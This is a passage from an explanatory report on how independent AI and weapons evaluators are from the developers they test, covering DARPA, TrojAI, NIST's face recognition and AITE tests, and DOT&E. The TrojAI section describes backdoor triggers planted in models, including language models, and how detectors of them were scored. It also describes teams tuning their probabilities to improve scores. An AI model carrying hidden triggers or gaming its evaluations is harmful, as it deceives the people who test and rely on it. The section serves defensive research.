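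DARPA again barred teams from doing both jobs, and this time it explicitly included subcontractors, so a company could not lead the evaluation while working for one of the mathematicians' teams. Kitware won a $3.7 million contract to run the testing and build the software for it, according to Kitware's *Guaranteeing Foundation Models for High-Stakes Settings* (2025).

Kitware is therefore both a grader and a performer, with its own product to deliver and targets to meet. A government team works with it on the tests, which gives DARPA a second view of them. Kitware also plans to use "evaluation cards" to record what each developer claims and under what conditions. If both sides agree on these before the test, they have less room to argue afterwards about what counts as success. But the mathematicians also help decide how they are tested, since DARPA asked them to propose tests and datasets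 in their plans for working with the evaluator.

Both solicitations ban a company from developing and grading in the same program, but a company can still grade in one program and be graded by another company elsewhere. Kitware's experience as a developer probably makes it a better evaluator, because it knows where such software tends to break. However, companies that expect to meet again as partners, rivals or graders might go easy on each other. Nothing suggests that this has happened in either program. A ban that covers one program at a time can't prevent it, but a ban across all programs would exclude many of the people who know how to do the work.

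### Hidden tests in TrojAI

IARPA's TrojAI program separated builders from graders more fully. It began work in 2020 on AI trojans, hidden behaviors that someone plants in a model and can later set off with a trigger. For example, a model might read traffic signs correctly but mistake a sign for a different one when it has a colored polygon on it. The program's teams had to write detectors, programs that examine a finished AI model and estimate the probability that it contains a trojan.

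According to IARPA (2024), the graders were NIST, the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory, the Software Engineering Institute and Sandia National Laboratories. None of them is an ordinary commercial contractor like CACI or Kitware. The four lead performers at the time were the chip designer Arm, the defense contractor Peraton and two research institutes, SRI International and the International Computer Science Institute.

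The graders needed many AI models with known trojans to test detectors, and they had to make these themselves. In *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) count 19,264 models over the whole program, about half of them with trojans. The models ranged from tiny networks to language models with nine billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The program ran in rounds, each with a new kind of model or trojan, and in most rounds the graders divided the models into three sets. They published the training set, kept the test set secret for scoring, and kept a third set secret as a check on the test set.

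Performers never received the secret test models. They packaged each detector with everything it needed to run and sent it to NIST, which ran it on a machine cut off from the internet and posted the score on a public leaderboard. IARPA wanted detectors that worked automatically, and a team that had the models could have inspected them by hand. This arrangement made testing harder, because research code often fails when its author isn't there to fix it.

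Keeping the test set secret doesn't by itself stop teams from tuning their detectors to it. Performers could submit a new detector about every 12 hours, and a team that keeps whatever raises its score will gradually fit its detector to the test set. The third set was meant to expose this, because a detector tuned to the test set should do worse on models that had never contributed to its score. The graders checked one image round by running its detectors on all three sets. Several did better on the published models than on the secret ones, so they had fitted the training data too closely. But they did not do significantly better on the test set than on the third set, which suggests that repeated submissions had not tuned them to the test set.

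Detectors that worked in one round often failed in another, even among the image rounds. One team's entries for the third round did well on that round's models but poorly on those from the rounds before and after. Another team's later detectors worked on a wider range of models. A high score showed only that a detector could find trojans like those in the current round, and a buyer would also want to know whether it could find others.

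### The wrong metric and the missing models

The graders made at least two choices that distorted the results, and discovered both themselves.

TrojAI initially scored detectors by cross-entropy, which penalizes a wrong answer more heavily the more confident it is. If a detector gives the correct answer a probability *p*, its penalty is −ln *p*. Guessing 50 percent every time gives an average penalty of about 0.69, and a team had to get below 0.345 to pass a round.

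A detector that classified 19 out of 20 models correctly, but always gave its answer a 99.9 percent probability, would receive a penalty of 6.9 for its one mistake. Its average penalty would be 0.346, and it would narrowly fail. A detector that classified only 18 correctly, but always gave its answer a 90 percent probability, would pass with an average penalty of 0.325. Performers noticed this and spent time adjusting their stated probabilities, for instance by capping them, which improved their scores without finding any more trojans.

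The program later made ROC-AUC its main metric. This is the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen model with a trojan higher than a randomly chosen clean one, so a perfect detector gets 1 and random guessing gets 0.5. Because only the order of the scores counts, teams no longer gain by capping their probabilities. But ROC-AUC doesn't provide a threshold for flagging a model, which someone checking a single suspicious model needs.

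The second choice was which models to include. In a 2024 round on language models, the graders admitted a model with trojans only if every trigger worked more than 95 percent of the time. Four teams' detectors got perfect scores. The graders then ran the same detectors on 12 rejected models with less reliable triggers. Performance varied widely and at worst was about as good as guessing.

The perfect scores were misleading, because a trojan that works only some of the time could still be useful to an attacker who can try it repeatedly. An outsider who saw only the leaderboard would have concluded that four teams had solved the problem. However, twelve models is a very small sample, and in an earlier round on question-answering models, the same kind of check lowered the typical detector's score by less than 0.05. The graders could run these checks only because they had kept the models they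 had rejected.

Even a test with thousands of models covers very little of what could go wrong. For one image round, the graders estimated that the settings they could vary allowed about 900 million different models, and they had analyzed around 300. Some clean models had also picked up accidental weaknesses that behaved much like trojans, which caused false alarms throughout the program. The graders tried to build clean models without such weaknesses but did not fully succeed.

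### One manager on both sides

In all three programs, the graders were independent of the developers in most important ways. They had their own staff and access to a great deal of information, and no developer could fire them. But the agency running the program paid both the graders and the developers. The agency's program manager typically shapes the solicitation, helps choose the teams, oversees the tests and recommends which teams to keep. Evaluators in DARPA's In the Moment program could suggest different metrics, but any change was "solely at DARPA's discretion".

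A program manager's career benefits when people regard the program as a success. Kristopher Reese, who managed TrojAI, told SIGNAL Media that the program had "a massive scientific impact", with more than 150 publications from performers and graders. His assessment may well be accurate, but because the graders' publications are part of that success, the graders also have a stake in the program's reputation.

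Rankings of the teams are probably trustworthy, because a program manager with several competing teams has little reason to protect one whose software doesn't work and needs accurate scores to decide whom to keep. Readers have more reason to doubt a claim that the program as a whole met its goals, because the manager benefits from that claim and also had a large say in the goals and the test.

TrojAI's final report is a partial counterexample. The manager, the graders and the performers wrote it together, yet they were blunt about what they failed to do. Reese and colleagues call the complete removal of trojans an unsolved problem, and they say that large language models make traditional detection methods "obsolete and computationally infeasible". These are serious admissions after several years of work on detection, but they are easier to make than some others, because a problem that turns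 out to be harder than expected is a good reason to fund another program. Reese and colleagues also write that TrojAI seems to be "ending too soon".

Defenders of the arrangement can argue that a more distant evaluator, such as an outside inspector who arrived only at the end, might have kept the bad metric. TrojAI's graders were in regular contact with the teams, saw them adjusting probabilities instead of improving their detectors, and could change the scoring for later rounds. DARPA scheduled In the Moment's early evaluation to refine its metrics before the results counted.

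This is a good argument for letting evaluators work closely with developers, but it doesn't explain why the program manager should have the last word on the metric. A manager who can replace a bad metric can also drop one that the program is about to fail, and outsiders may not be able to tell which happened. TrojAI's leaderboard reduced this problem by showing several metrics side by side, including ROC-AUC before it became the main one. Agencies could go further by requiring someone outside the program to approve any change made after the first scores come in, and by publishing results under both the old and the new metric.

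## How does NIST test algorithms that others build?

When NIST graded detectors for TrojAI, it worked for a program that was also paying the developers. NIST also runs its own evaluations, which are open to companies and universities it doesn't fund. NIST staff don't have to show that a favored team's face recognition software reached its target, so they avoid most of the pressure that a DARPA program manager faces.

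NIST is a measurement agency. Congress founded it in 1901 as the National Bureau of Standards, and its traditional work includes weights, lengths and reference materials. Software sellers each measure performance in their own way, so buyers can't compare the numbers. A similar problem led countries to standardize weights. NIST sells no software, so competitors have little reason to suspect it of favoring its own product. It doesn't regulate them either, so a bad score is embarrassing and may reduce sales, but it doesn't bring a fine. Other agencies can also lend NIST photographs that no company could collect.

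NIST began scoring speech recognition systems for DARPA in the 1980s and started evaluating text retrieval in 1992. Its work on identifying people is older, and NIST says it has nearly five decades of experience in that area.

### Pooling search results

The Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), which NIST started with DARPA's support, is a yearly evaluation of search software. Search is hard to score because nobody knows all the right answers. A complete answer key for half a million documents and 50 search topics would take 25 million judgments.

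TREC avoids this problem by pooling. Each team runs its software on the same documents and topics, and sends NIST a ranked list for every topic. NIST takes the top documents from each list, often the first 100, merges them and removes duplicates. A human assessor then marks each document in the pool as relevant or not, without knowing which team found it. If 40 lists contribute 100 documents each, the assessor reads at most 4,000 for that topic, and usually far fewer because the lists overlap. NIST treats all documents outside the pool as irrelevant.

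This shortcut can penalize a new kind of search engine. If the engine finds a relevant document that none of the pooled systems ranked highly, the document counts as a mistake. The computer scientist Justin Zobel found in 1998 that TREC's rankings appeared reliable but that the pools had probably missed many relevant documents.

TREC teams run their own software and send in only the results. This costs little, and researchers who want to learn from one another have little reason to cheat. But a dishonest team could read the topics first and secretly adjust its software to do better on them. Face recognition companies compete for government contracts, and NIST requires them to submit their software.

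### The face recognition test, step by step

NIST used to test face recognition every two to four years. Companies wanted more frequent tests as the technology improved, according to Route Fifty's *How NIST helps facial recognition make better matches* (2018), and since 2017 developers have been able to submit software at any time. NIST long called the testing program the Face Recognition Vendor Test and now calls it the Face Recognition Technology Evaluation.

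A developer first signs a participation agreement. It then fits its software to a standard interface so that NIST's programs can call it, tests it on some sample images, encrypts it, and sends it to NIST. Instructions for a related test of faces in video, NIST's *FRTE Face In Video Evaluation (FIVE) 2024*, describe these steps and state that entry is free and open to developers worldwide. The software arrives compiled into machine code, so NIST can run it without seeing the source code. This protects trade secrets but makes errors harder for NIST to explain than to measure.

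*Face Recognition Vendor Test Ongoing Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019) describes the next steps. NIST repeats the sample run on its own machines to check that the software gives identical outputs. It then times the software and returns it if it is too slow. The full evaluation begins only after these checks and uses photographs that NIST keeps to itself. The software may not learn from these photographs or contact any other computer. If NIST catches the software trying to open a connection, it will stop all the submitting organization's tests and delete all that organization's reports.

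NIST then publishes the results under the developer's name and updates the comparison whenever another algorithm finishes testing. The main results pages list only each developer's two most recent algorithms. Grother and colleagues acknowledge that this may leave out an older algorithm that is better than both. The limit prevents a company from submitting for years and keeping its luckiest score on display, though it seems unfair to a developer whose older algorithm is better. Developers on Chatbot Arena, by contrast, could keep their weaker scores private.

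### False matches and false non-matches

Face recognition software compares two photographs and gives them a similarity score. The operator sets a threshold, and the software declares a match if the score reaches it. NIST defines the false match rate as the share of comparisons between different people that score at or above the threshold, and the false non-match rate as the share of comparisons between two images of the same person that score below it.

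Suppose a border agency tests face recognition software on 10,000 pairs of photographs of the same person and one million pairs of different people. At the threshold the agency chose, the software rejects 150 of the same-person pairs, so the false non-match rate is 1.5 percent. It accepts 10 of the different-person pairs, so the false match rate is 0.001 percent, or 1 in 100,000. Raising the threshold might cut false matches from 10 to 1 but increase false non-matches from 150 to 300.

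Neither the false match rate nor the rate of missed matches means much alone, because software that rejects everybody never makes a false match. NIST therefore holds the false match rate fixed and compares algorithms by how many true matches they miss.

Searching a database is harder than checking one traveler against one passport. If each comparison worked like a passport check with a false match rate of 1 in a million, comparing a stranger with 12 million stored faces would produce about 12 false matches. NIST tests these searches separately and reports how often a search for someone who isn't in the database returns someone else. In a police search, that error could lead to a false accusation.

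### The 2019 study and current results

In December 2019, NIST published a study of how face recognition errors varied by age, sex, and race or country of birth. It tested nearly 200 algorithms on 18.27 million images of 8.49 million people, all from State Department, Homeland Security and FBI databases, according to infoDOCKET's *New NIST Study Evaluates Effects of Race, Age, Sex on Face Recognition* (2019). Few outsiders could have assembled this collection. The mugshots were labeled with race, but the other sets had only country of birth, so NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2019) limited its country-of-birth analysis to 24 countries with relatively little long-distance immigration.

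Many algorithms produced 10 to 100 times as many false matches for Asian and African American faces as for white faces in one-to-one comparisons. The Security Industry Association (2020), a trade group, replied that the false match rates were usually small. Only four of 116 algorithms had a rate above 1 percent for any group in the mugshot data. In one example, the rate was 0.025 percent for Black men and 0.1 percent for Black women. The point is fair for unlocking a phone but weaker for searching a large database, where a small rate applies to millions of comparisons.

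Those algorithms are now at least seven years old, and the technology has improved a great deal. In a talk, NIST's Patrick Grother showed how algorithms scored two photographs of John Lennon taken about five years apart. Two algorithms from 2014 failed to match them, while algorithms from 2024 and 2025 matched them strongly. For one of the 2014 algorithms, a threshold low enough to accept the pair would also have accepted nearly half of all pairs of different people.

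By March 2026, developers had submitted more than 350 algorithms to the one-to-one test. Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm* reports that a newcomer ranked 112th on border photographs missed 1.08 percent of true matches at a false match rate of 1 in a million. The best algorithms miss fewer than 1 in 1,000 true matches on mugshots taken a short time apart, at a false match rate of 1 in 100,000, according to a November report card from NIST (2026).

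Error rates still differ between groups. In the same report card, women commonly have higher false match rates than men, and the oldest and youngest people tend to have higher rates too. Verihubs, which sells identity software, quotes an example from a NIST report later than the 2019 study. At a threshold that gave Polish men aged 35 to 50 a false match rate of 1 in 25,000, the rate for Nigerian women aged 65 and over was about 1 in 35, or roughly 700 times as high. However, NIST found that the rate of missed matches depended more on the algorithm than on a person's group.

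Independent government testing may have helped face recognition improve. HSToday's *Identity Technology Challenges Are Accelerating Long Term Results* reports that the Department of Homeland Security ran trials of three identity technologies and got the best results from face recognition. The department suggested that decades of such testing may be one reason, since the other two technologies had had less of it. That is plausible, but face recognition also benefited enormously from neural networks, which would have improved it without NIST.

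### Why hide the data and limit submissions?

Suppose 20 developers each submit a system that would get 80 percent of answers right in the long run, and NIST tests them all on the same 1,000 hidden items. Each score has a standard error, the typical size of its chance error, of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 1,000), or about 1.3 percentage points. If the systems make independent errors, the best of the 20 scores will on average be 1.87 standard errors above 80 percent, or about 82.4 percent. The winning developer can then advertise a 2.4-point advantage that is due entirely to chance.

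In practice, all the systems are tested on the same items and tend to fail on the same blurry photographs. If the correlation between any two systems' errors is *ρ*, the winner's expected luck is multiplied by √(1 − *ρ*). At a correlation of 0.75, it falls to about 1.2 points. The rest of the chance error moves all the scores together, because an easy batch of items raises every score. Shared items therefore make the ranking more reliable but leave each system's score as uncertain as before.

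Shared test items also make it easier to compare two systems. Suppose one scores 82 percent and the other 80. If each were tested on a different set of 1,000 items, the gap would have a standard error of about 1.8 points, and chance could easily explain it. Now suppose both were tested on the same 1,000 items and their results differed on only 100, with the first system right on 60 of those and the second on 40. The standard error would be only 1 point, making the lead more convincing.

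Even when the test data is hidden, the winning score can be partly luck, because a system can do well by chance on items its developer has never seen. Developers can also still tune their systems gradually through repeated submissions, which TrojAI's graders checked for.

NIST therefore accepts one submission from each developer every four months. Grother and colleagues say the limit is meant to slow this kind of tuning and save computing time. It still applied in 2025, according to *Face Technology Evaluations* (2016), a page NIST keeps up to date. At this rate, a developer needs more than six years to make 20 submissions, while a TrojAI team could have made them in ten days. NIST also requires an organizational email address and a substantial website, which presumably makes it harder to get extra attempts under invented names.

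Testing on new data is a better remedy, because it exposes scores inflated by luck as well as by tuning. For example, if NIST obtains a new set of passport photographs, it can run each developer's two latest algorithms on that set.

Chance affects the top of the rankings even in very large tests. An algorithm that misses 1 in 1,000 true matches will miss only about 10 of 10,000 matching pairs, so a few difficult photographs can decide whether it ranks first or fifth.

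### The AI Technology Evaluation

On July 27, 2026, NIST announced a program that applies the same approach to more general AI models. The AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) starts with vision-language models, which take images and text as input. NIST's *AITE Overview* lists three tests:

| Test | Hidden data | What the model must do |
|---|---|---|
| Quantum dots | 641 images of measurements from tiny devices that trap electrons | Give the probability that an image shows no dot, one dot or two |
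| Genomics | 10,000 images of DNA sequencing data | Say whether a list of genetic variants is entirely correct |
| Public safety | 3,000 sets of three video frames | Say whether an emergency is taking place |

Outside organizations can take part as model providers or data providers. A model provider submits a model and learns how it compares with others on the same data. A data provider submits an unpublished dataset and a task, and learns how leading models perform on it. A hospital, for example, could find out how well those models read its scans without releasing the scans. An organization that did both would know the test its own model was taking, so NIST will have to keep the roles separate, much as DARPA bars teams from both building and grading in the same program.

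Anyone who accepts the rules may apply. NIST tests models in the order they arrive and posts the results with the submitting organization's name. According to NIST's *FAQs*, the agency protects models and data as controlled unclassified information, the government's category for sensitive but not secret material. The program will grow in four phases, and NIST hopes to eventually have hundreds of tests.

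At launch, AITE had results for only one model, an open-source model from fall 2025 that NIST labels "Example Model 1". NIST's *AITE Test Results* shows that the model did badly on two of the three tests. Its average error rate on genomics was 56 percent, worse than the 50 percent it would have gotten by giving the same answer every time. On quantum dots, its error score was 0.27 (lower is better), while giving each of the three possibilities a one-third chance, without looking at the image, would have scored 0.22 or less.

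The public safety result looks much better, at 0.069, but it depends heavily on how NIST weighs the two kinds of error. NIST (2026) assumes in the test's specification that 1 percent of scenes show an emergency, and it counts a false alarm 20 times as heavily as a missed emergency. The score is the miss rate plus 1,980 times the false alarm rate, so with only 3,000 trials, a single false alarm would add at least 0.66. If NIST used these published weights, the model must have raised no false alarms and missed about 7 percent of the emergencies.

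These weights might suit a dispatcher responsible for thousands of cameras that rarely show an emergency. A fire department might think a missed emergency is 20 times as bad as a false alarm. That would reduce the multiplier from 1,980 to about 5 and could change which model ranks first. Keeping the test data hidden can't settle which weights are right, but NIST publishes the formula, so outsiders can see its choice and dispute it.

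### Limits of voluntary testing

Entry is voluntary, so the rankings cover only developers that chose to take part. Face recognition companies have good reason to enter because government customers pay attention to the results. US Customs and Border Protection relies partly on NIST to evaluate the algorithms it uses, according to FedScoop. Companies can also advertise a good rank. IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced in August that it had come first in most scenarios in NIST's database-search test, including one with 12 million identities.

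AITE offers less benefit and more risk to developers of the strongest general AI models. NIST can be sure its data stays hidden only if it runs a model on its own machines. If it sent the images to a company's servers, as ordinary customers do, it would have to trust the company not to keep them. The example model was open source, so NIST could avoid this problem. To have a closed model tested this way, a company would have to give the government a copy of its most valuable product. A March 2026 NIST presentation shows the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests frontier models, as separate from the laboratory that runs AITE.

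The tests also depend on money from Congress and on other agencies' willingness to share data. When funding lapsed in fall 2025, NIST stopped updating most of its website, including the main page for the face tests. Earlier that year, it had paused its face and iris tests for about a month to update its computers, according to Biometric Update's *Daon, Pixel in image quality pole positions*. A month's pause does little harm, but a longer one would leave buyers relying on old results or the companies' own claims.

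Even a current score may not predict how a system performs in use. In an earlier simulation of passengers boarding flights, NIST found that the seven best algorithms identified at least 99.5 percent of them on the first attempt, using one stored photograph of each passenger. Customs and Border Protection's working system had an average match rate of 98 percent. On a flight with 420 passengers, those rates mean about two failures and about eight, respectively. The software and photographs differed, so the figures don't show how much accuracy is lost in an airport. But cameras and lighting clearly matter. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* warns that underexposing people with dark skin, or failing to adjust a camera for very tall or short people, can cause missed matches.

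A buyer may not get the software that NIST tested. The agreement for one of NIST's fingerprint tests allows developers to enter software that isn't in use or on sale, as long as it is stable. NIST also states that its results are not endorsements, and it warns AITE participants not to expect similar performance on new data or tasks.

In August 2026, NIST released a draft method for organizations to build their own evaluations of AI systems instead of relying on "one-size-fits-all tests" (ANSI, *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework*, 2026). An airport could use NIST's rankings to choose three or four algorithms, but it would still have to test them with its own cameras, staff and passengers.

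## What legal protections does the Pentagon's operational test office have?

By law, the Pentagon can't put most major weapons into full production until they have completed operational testing and the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) has reported on the results. NIST's tests, by contrast, are voluntary for companies. Two sections of Title 10 of the US Code, which governs the armed forces, protect the director's position and set the rules for operational testing.

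### Why Congress created the office

By the early 1980s, each military service had its own independent test organization. GAO had supported these organizations and thought testing had improved since the early 1970s. But in *Adequacy of Department of Defense Operational Test and Evaluation* (1983), GAO's Frank Conahan told a Senate committee that the services were still approving weapons before testing them or despite the test results.

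In July 1979, the Air Force approved production of new electronics for its B-52 bombers, 11 months before it started operational testing. It had only a few of the simulators it needed to imitate enemy defenses, and some of those malfunctioned. The test manager told GAO that he couldn't be confident the system would counter the threat, but the Air Force deployed it anyway. In 1981, the Pentagon as a whole had simulators for only 61 percent of the threats from surface-to-air missile radars and for none of the airborne or shipborne jammers.

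In 1982 the Navy's Operational Test and Evaluation Force found that the F/A-18's range was inadequate for attack missions, among other faults, and recommended against approving the aircraft for service. That December the Navy recommended full production anyway, saying it had fixed or would fix the problems. The Pentagon's summary for Congress left out the range problem. Its summary on the Sergeant York antiaircraft gun also left out weaknesses that Army testers had found.

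At the same hearing, Senator William Roth said that contractors wanted to reach production as fast as possible and that Pentagon officials did too, because "their reputations are at stake" (reproduced in Acquisition Talk, *Why weapon systems are inadequately tested*, 2019). He saw many benefits in that urgency, as long as someone independent checked what the weapon could do. Senator David Pryor, who wrote the law with Roth, Nancy Kassebaum, Charles Grassley and others, later compared testing without the office to "students grading their own exams" (Pryor (1995), in *Operational Test and Evaluation*).

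Conahan supported the bill's aim but said that a new director was only one way to achieve it. He said the services' testers might instead report directly to the Secretary of Defense, and perhaps to Congress. That arrangement could have addressed the F/A-18 problem, though probably not the shortage of simulators. Congress chose to create a director, and the law took effect in November 1983.

### Who runs the tests?

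The services still run the tests, through operational test agencies that are separate from the offices buying the weapons. An agency plans the test, has ordinary troops use the weapon, collects the data and writes a report. But the agency belongs to a service that usually wants the weapon, and the agency's superiors can overrule it, as happened in the Navy.

DOT&E works for the Secretary of Defense, outside the military services. It approves test plans, sends observers, analyzes the results and writes its own report. According to its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), DOT&E was overseeing 173 systems at the end of September 2025. Over the preceding year, it approved 28 test strategies or master plans, which cover all of a program's testing, and 87 plans for individual tests.

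DOT&E rejected only one master plan and one test plan that year, both because the programs lacked the resources to check the simulations they relied on. But DOT&E often attaches conditions to its approvals, such as testing all of a system's intended capabilities, and a service that expects a rejection can change its plan first, so the low number of rejections doesn't mean that DOT&E approves almost anything.

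### The director's position

Section 139 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code, *Director of Operational Test and Evaluation*, covers the director's appointment, powers and duties. The President appoints a civilian with the Senate's consent, based solely on fitness for the job and without regard to party. The President can remove the director but must tell both houses of Congress why. Because the section doesn't limit the acceptable reasons or give the director a fixed term, the requirement to explain a removal makes it more embarrassing but doesn't prevent it.

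The protections also depend on the office having a director. The first, John Krings, took office in April 1985, almost 18 months after the law took effect. The dates in DOT&E's *Directors, Past & Present* show that the office has gone without an appointed director for about nine of its 43 years, including from January 2025 to March 2026, when Amy Henninger took over. A temporary head hasn't been confirmed by the Senate for the job and can lose it as soon as the President fills the vacancy.

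The office's director and staff are independent of all Pentagon officials responsible for developing and buying weapons. The director may also speak to the Secretary and Deputy Secretary of Defense "without obtaining the approval or concurrence of any other official" in the department.

The law was stronger until 1993, when it had the director report "directly, without intervening review or approval, to the Secretary of Defense personally", according to notes in the U.S. Code. Congress deleted that sentence in November 1993 and added the present one in October 1994. For most of the time in between, the office had only an acting head. The current wording guarantees the director access to the Secretary but no longer requires the director to report to the Secretary personally. However, a Pentagon description of the post, *Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E)*, places the director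 under the Secretary's "authority, direction, and control". That keeps acquisition officials out of the chain of command but does not protect the director from a Secretary who wants the weapon being tested.

The director can't be responsible for developmental testing and may only advise the officials who run it. A director who had helped find and fix a weapon's faults might later be reluctant to conclude that the fixes had failed. The drawback is that DOT&E has less control over testing when faults are cheapest to fix.

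The director can see any record or data in the Department of Defense that the director considers necessary, including data on the simulations that the services plan to use in operational tests. This lets the evaluator decide what is relevant, which is unusual among the arrangements described so far. But the access covers only what the department has, so it doesn't clearly extend to test data that a contractor never handed over.

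The services must promptly send DOT&E their operational test results, and the director can place observers at both the test and the preparations for it. The Stimson Center's *Are We in a Pentagon Wars 2.0?* describes a test, ordered by Colonel James Burton, in which Soviet weapons would hit a Bradley armored vehicle loaded with fuel and ammunition. The night before, soldiers replaced the ammunition with cans of water, which an observer who arrived only for the firing could have missed. The switch made the Bradley look safer than it would be in combat.

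The office's director must send an annual report to Congress and Pentagon leaders at the same time, by January 31. If the report is classified, Congress must also get an unclassified version. The director must ask the military services for comments and print them in an appendix, but can publish the report without them if they come late. The director must also answer requests from congressional committees about operational testing.

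These duties have not always been secure. In 2016 Congress set the annual report requirement to expire in 2021. It postponed the expiration date twice and then removed it in December 2021. The latest report, dated March 2026, was late.

The President's budget must show the office's funding separately, which makes cuts easier for Congress to see. The law also entitles the director to "sufficient" professional staff, but it gives no number and did not prevent deep staff cuts in 2025. That December, Congress required the Secretary to request enough money for the office to do its work.

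In the same month, Congress gave the director a new duty that may have the opposite effect. The duty, now first on the section's list, is to make sure that operational testing supports the objectives of the defense acquisition system. An official who wants a weapon sooner could cite it when asking for a shorter test, though one could also read it as a harmless reminder that tests should be useful to the people who buy weapons.

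### The rules for full production

Section 4171 of the U.S. Code, *Operational Test and Evaluation of Defense Acquisition Programs*, connects the office's work to the production decision. The Pentagon usually buys an early batch of a new weapon before committing to the full order, a stage called low-rate initial production. A major weapon can't go beyond that batch until it has completed its initial operational test. Computer modeling, simulation and reviews of documents don't count as an operational test on their own.

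The test can't begin until the director has approved the plan, including its funding, in writing. For major programs, the director also decides how many units to buy for testing. Afterwards, the director reports whether the testing was adequate and whether the results confirm that the weapon is effective and suitable for combat. Because these are separate findings, a program can't count an inadequate test as a success just because nothing went wrong.

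The report goes to the Secretary and to the armed services and appropriations committees of both houses. The committees must get it in "precisely the same form and with precisely the same content" as the Secretary did, so the Secretary may attach comments but can't edit it. The Pentagon can't make its final decision on full production until the committees have the report. These rules address the omissions that Conahan described in 1983.

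Three rules limit the developer's influence over the test:

- The contractor's employees can't help conduct the initial operational test, unless the Pentagon plans to have them operate, maintain or support the weapon in combat. In that case, they can do the same work in the test.
- DOT&E can't hire anyone to advise on testing a system that they helped develop, produce or test. The director can waive this rule in writing, but the Pentagon's Inspector General must review every waiver and report on it.
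- A contractor that worked on the system can't help set the criteria for collecting data or judging performance, unless its only role was testing for the government. The director has no power to waive this rule.

The program being tested pays for the required tests, so DOT&E's small budget doesn't limit how much testing a weapon gets. But this also gives a program manager who is short of money a reason to propose a smaller test, as with software checking on the Shuttle. The main safeguard is the director's power to reject an underfunded test plan.

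### An invented program

Suppose the Army wants 600 truck-mounted guns to shoot down small drones, and needs them to stop at least 80 percent of the drones they face. The guns actually stop only 65 percent. The Army has bought 40 of them in low-rate production.

The Army's test agency proposes a trial against ten drones. If each drone is an independent trial, a gun this weak still has about a 26 percent chance of stopping eight or more. The director refuses to approve the plan and asks for 50 drones, which cuts the chance of stopping 80 percent of them to less than 2 percent. The program must pay for the additional 40. The director also sets the number of test guns at six.

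Soldiers from an ordinary unit operate the guns. The manufacturer's engineers stay away, but two of its mechanics take part because the Army plans to send company mechanics with the guns in wartime. DOT&E's observers watch the crews set up and check that the drones fly at realistic speeds. The guns stop 32 of the 50 drones, or 64 percent, and do worst at night.

The Army's test agency reports these results, and the Army passes them to DOT&E. The director reports that the testing was adequate but that the gun is not effective. The Army replies that new software will fix the nighttime problem. The Secretary sends the director's report to the committees with a comment supporting the Army's view.

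The director's report informs the production decision, but the director cannot veto it. Once the committees have the report, the Secretary can lawfully order all 600 guns. Congress could respond by cutting the funding, but it does not have to act.

The director can veto the test plan, which delays the test and therefore full production. The veto is meant to secure a good test, and it ends once the test has taken place. There is a reasonable case for leaving the final decision to the Secretary. A gun that stops 64 percent of drones may be far better than whatever the soldiers have now, and the director isn't responsible for weighing that against cost or the urgency of a war. The law makes it harder for the Secretary to choose the gun while hiding its test results.

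Soldiers may also receive some guns before the director issues the report. Section 4171 sets no limit on the size of the early batch, and it allows the Pentagon to start using a weapon before the final production decision. In that case, the director must report as soon as practicable.

### Contractors who judged systems they had worked on

DOT&E was legally separate from developers from the start, but it relied heavily on contractors who were not. GAO's *The Director, Operational Test and Evaluation's Controls Over Contractors* (1990) found that about 90 percent of the office's $34.8 million budget for fiscal years 1987 to 1989 went to contractors. Private companies received $18.5 million, and the Institute for Defense Analyses, an FFRDC, received $12.5 million.

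In June 1989, a Senate subcommittee chaired by Pryor held a hearing on these contractors and found that some private companies were assessing operational tests of weapons they had helped develop. Congress banned this in November unless the director granted a waiver, and DOT&E stopped using private contractors in March 1990. GAO therefore examined the institute instead of the companies' conflicts, since the institute was by then doing all of the office's contracted work on operational testing.

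GAO agreed that the institute was a better choice. The institute had no commercial interest in weapons and did not work for the military services. But GAO found that three of the institute's more than 50 consultants had helped assess programs they had previously been involved in. One had worked on the requirements for a new Army helicopter at a private company, which later prepared a proposal for a winning developer. The other two had held senior posts overseeing military space programs.

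GAO also found three cases in which the institute itself had advised acquisition officials on a choice of weapons and had assignments from DOT&E on testing the same weapons. In one, it compared aircraft for the Army's scout and attack missions and was then due to assess the tests of the helicopter the Army selected. In a fourth case, involving an air defense system, the same staff did nearly identical work on developmental and operational testing.

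GAO had no basis to conclude that the consultants' past work had affected their advice. It also found that DOT&E had followed the contracting rules, which did not require the institute to disclose these conflicts. GAO recommended that DOT&E require disclosure. The institute went further and promised that the division doing this work would stop taking tasks from other sponsors on systems that DOT&E oversaw, except for live-fire testing (which measures the damage weapons do).

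The December 2025 amendments revive this issue by encouraging the director to use FFRDCs. FFRDC staff may help plan tests, analyze data and draft reports, and may provide "technical expertise and support to program offices". If an FFRDC helps a program office solve a problem and then drafts DOT&E's report on the result, it will have much the same conflict that GAO described in 1990.

### How independent is the office?

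The scores below are judgments about the legal protections, applied to the five dimensions of separation.

| Dimension | Score | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom it answers to | Medium | Independent of developers and acquisition officials | The President can remove the director for any reason |
| Who pays | Medium | Its own line in the President's budget | Tested programs pay for their own tests |
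| Who staffs it | Medium to weak | A legal right to sufficient staff | No minimum number, and heavy use of outside help |
| What it may see | Strong | All department records the director considers necessary | No clear right to a contractor's own files |
| Who controls publication and use | Strong on publication, weak on use | Congress gets the unedited report | The Secretary can approve the weapon anyway |

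The law protects the office better from weapons contractors and the military services than from the Secretary of Defense and the President. That was a sensible priority in 1983, when Congress created the office, because the documented failures came mostly from services protecting their own programs. But it leaves the office less protected when the Secretary wants faster approval or a smaller test office.

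### Changes to the law

Congress can repeal these protections. In 1995 a House committee recommended repealing section 139, and House and Senate negotiators considered including the repeal in that year's defense bill. Some negotiators wanted to shrink the Secretary's staff, but Pryor and his allies replied that DOT&E was already one of the smallest offices in the Pentagon. The Senate had voted unanimously in August to support the office, and section 139 survived.

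In December 2025, Congress left both sections in place but created an exception to part of section 4171. The Secretary can put programs on an "alternative test and evaluation pathway", which exempts them from the initial operational test. Programs for software and related hardware that began on or after December 18, 2025 qualify automatically, and these will include much military AI. DOT&E can't require these programs to follow a particular test plan or get its approval before testing.

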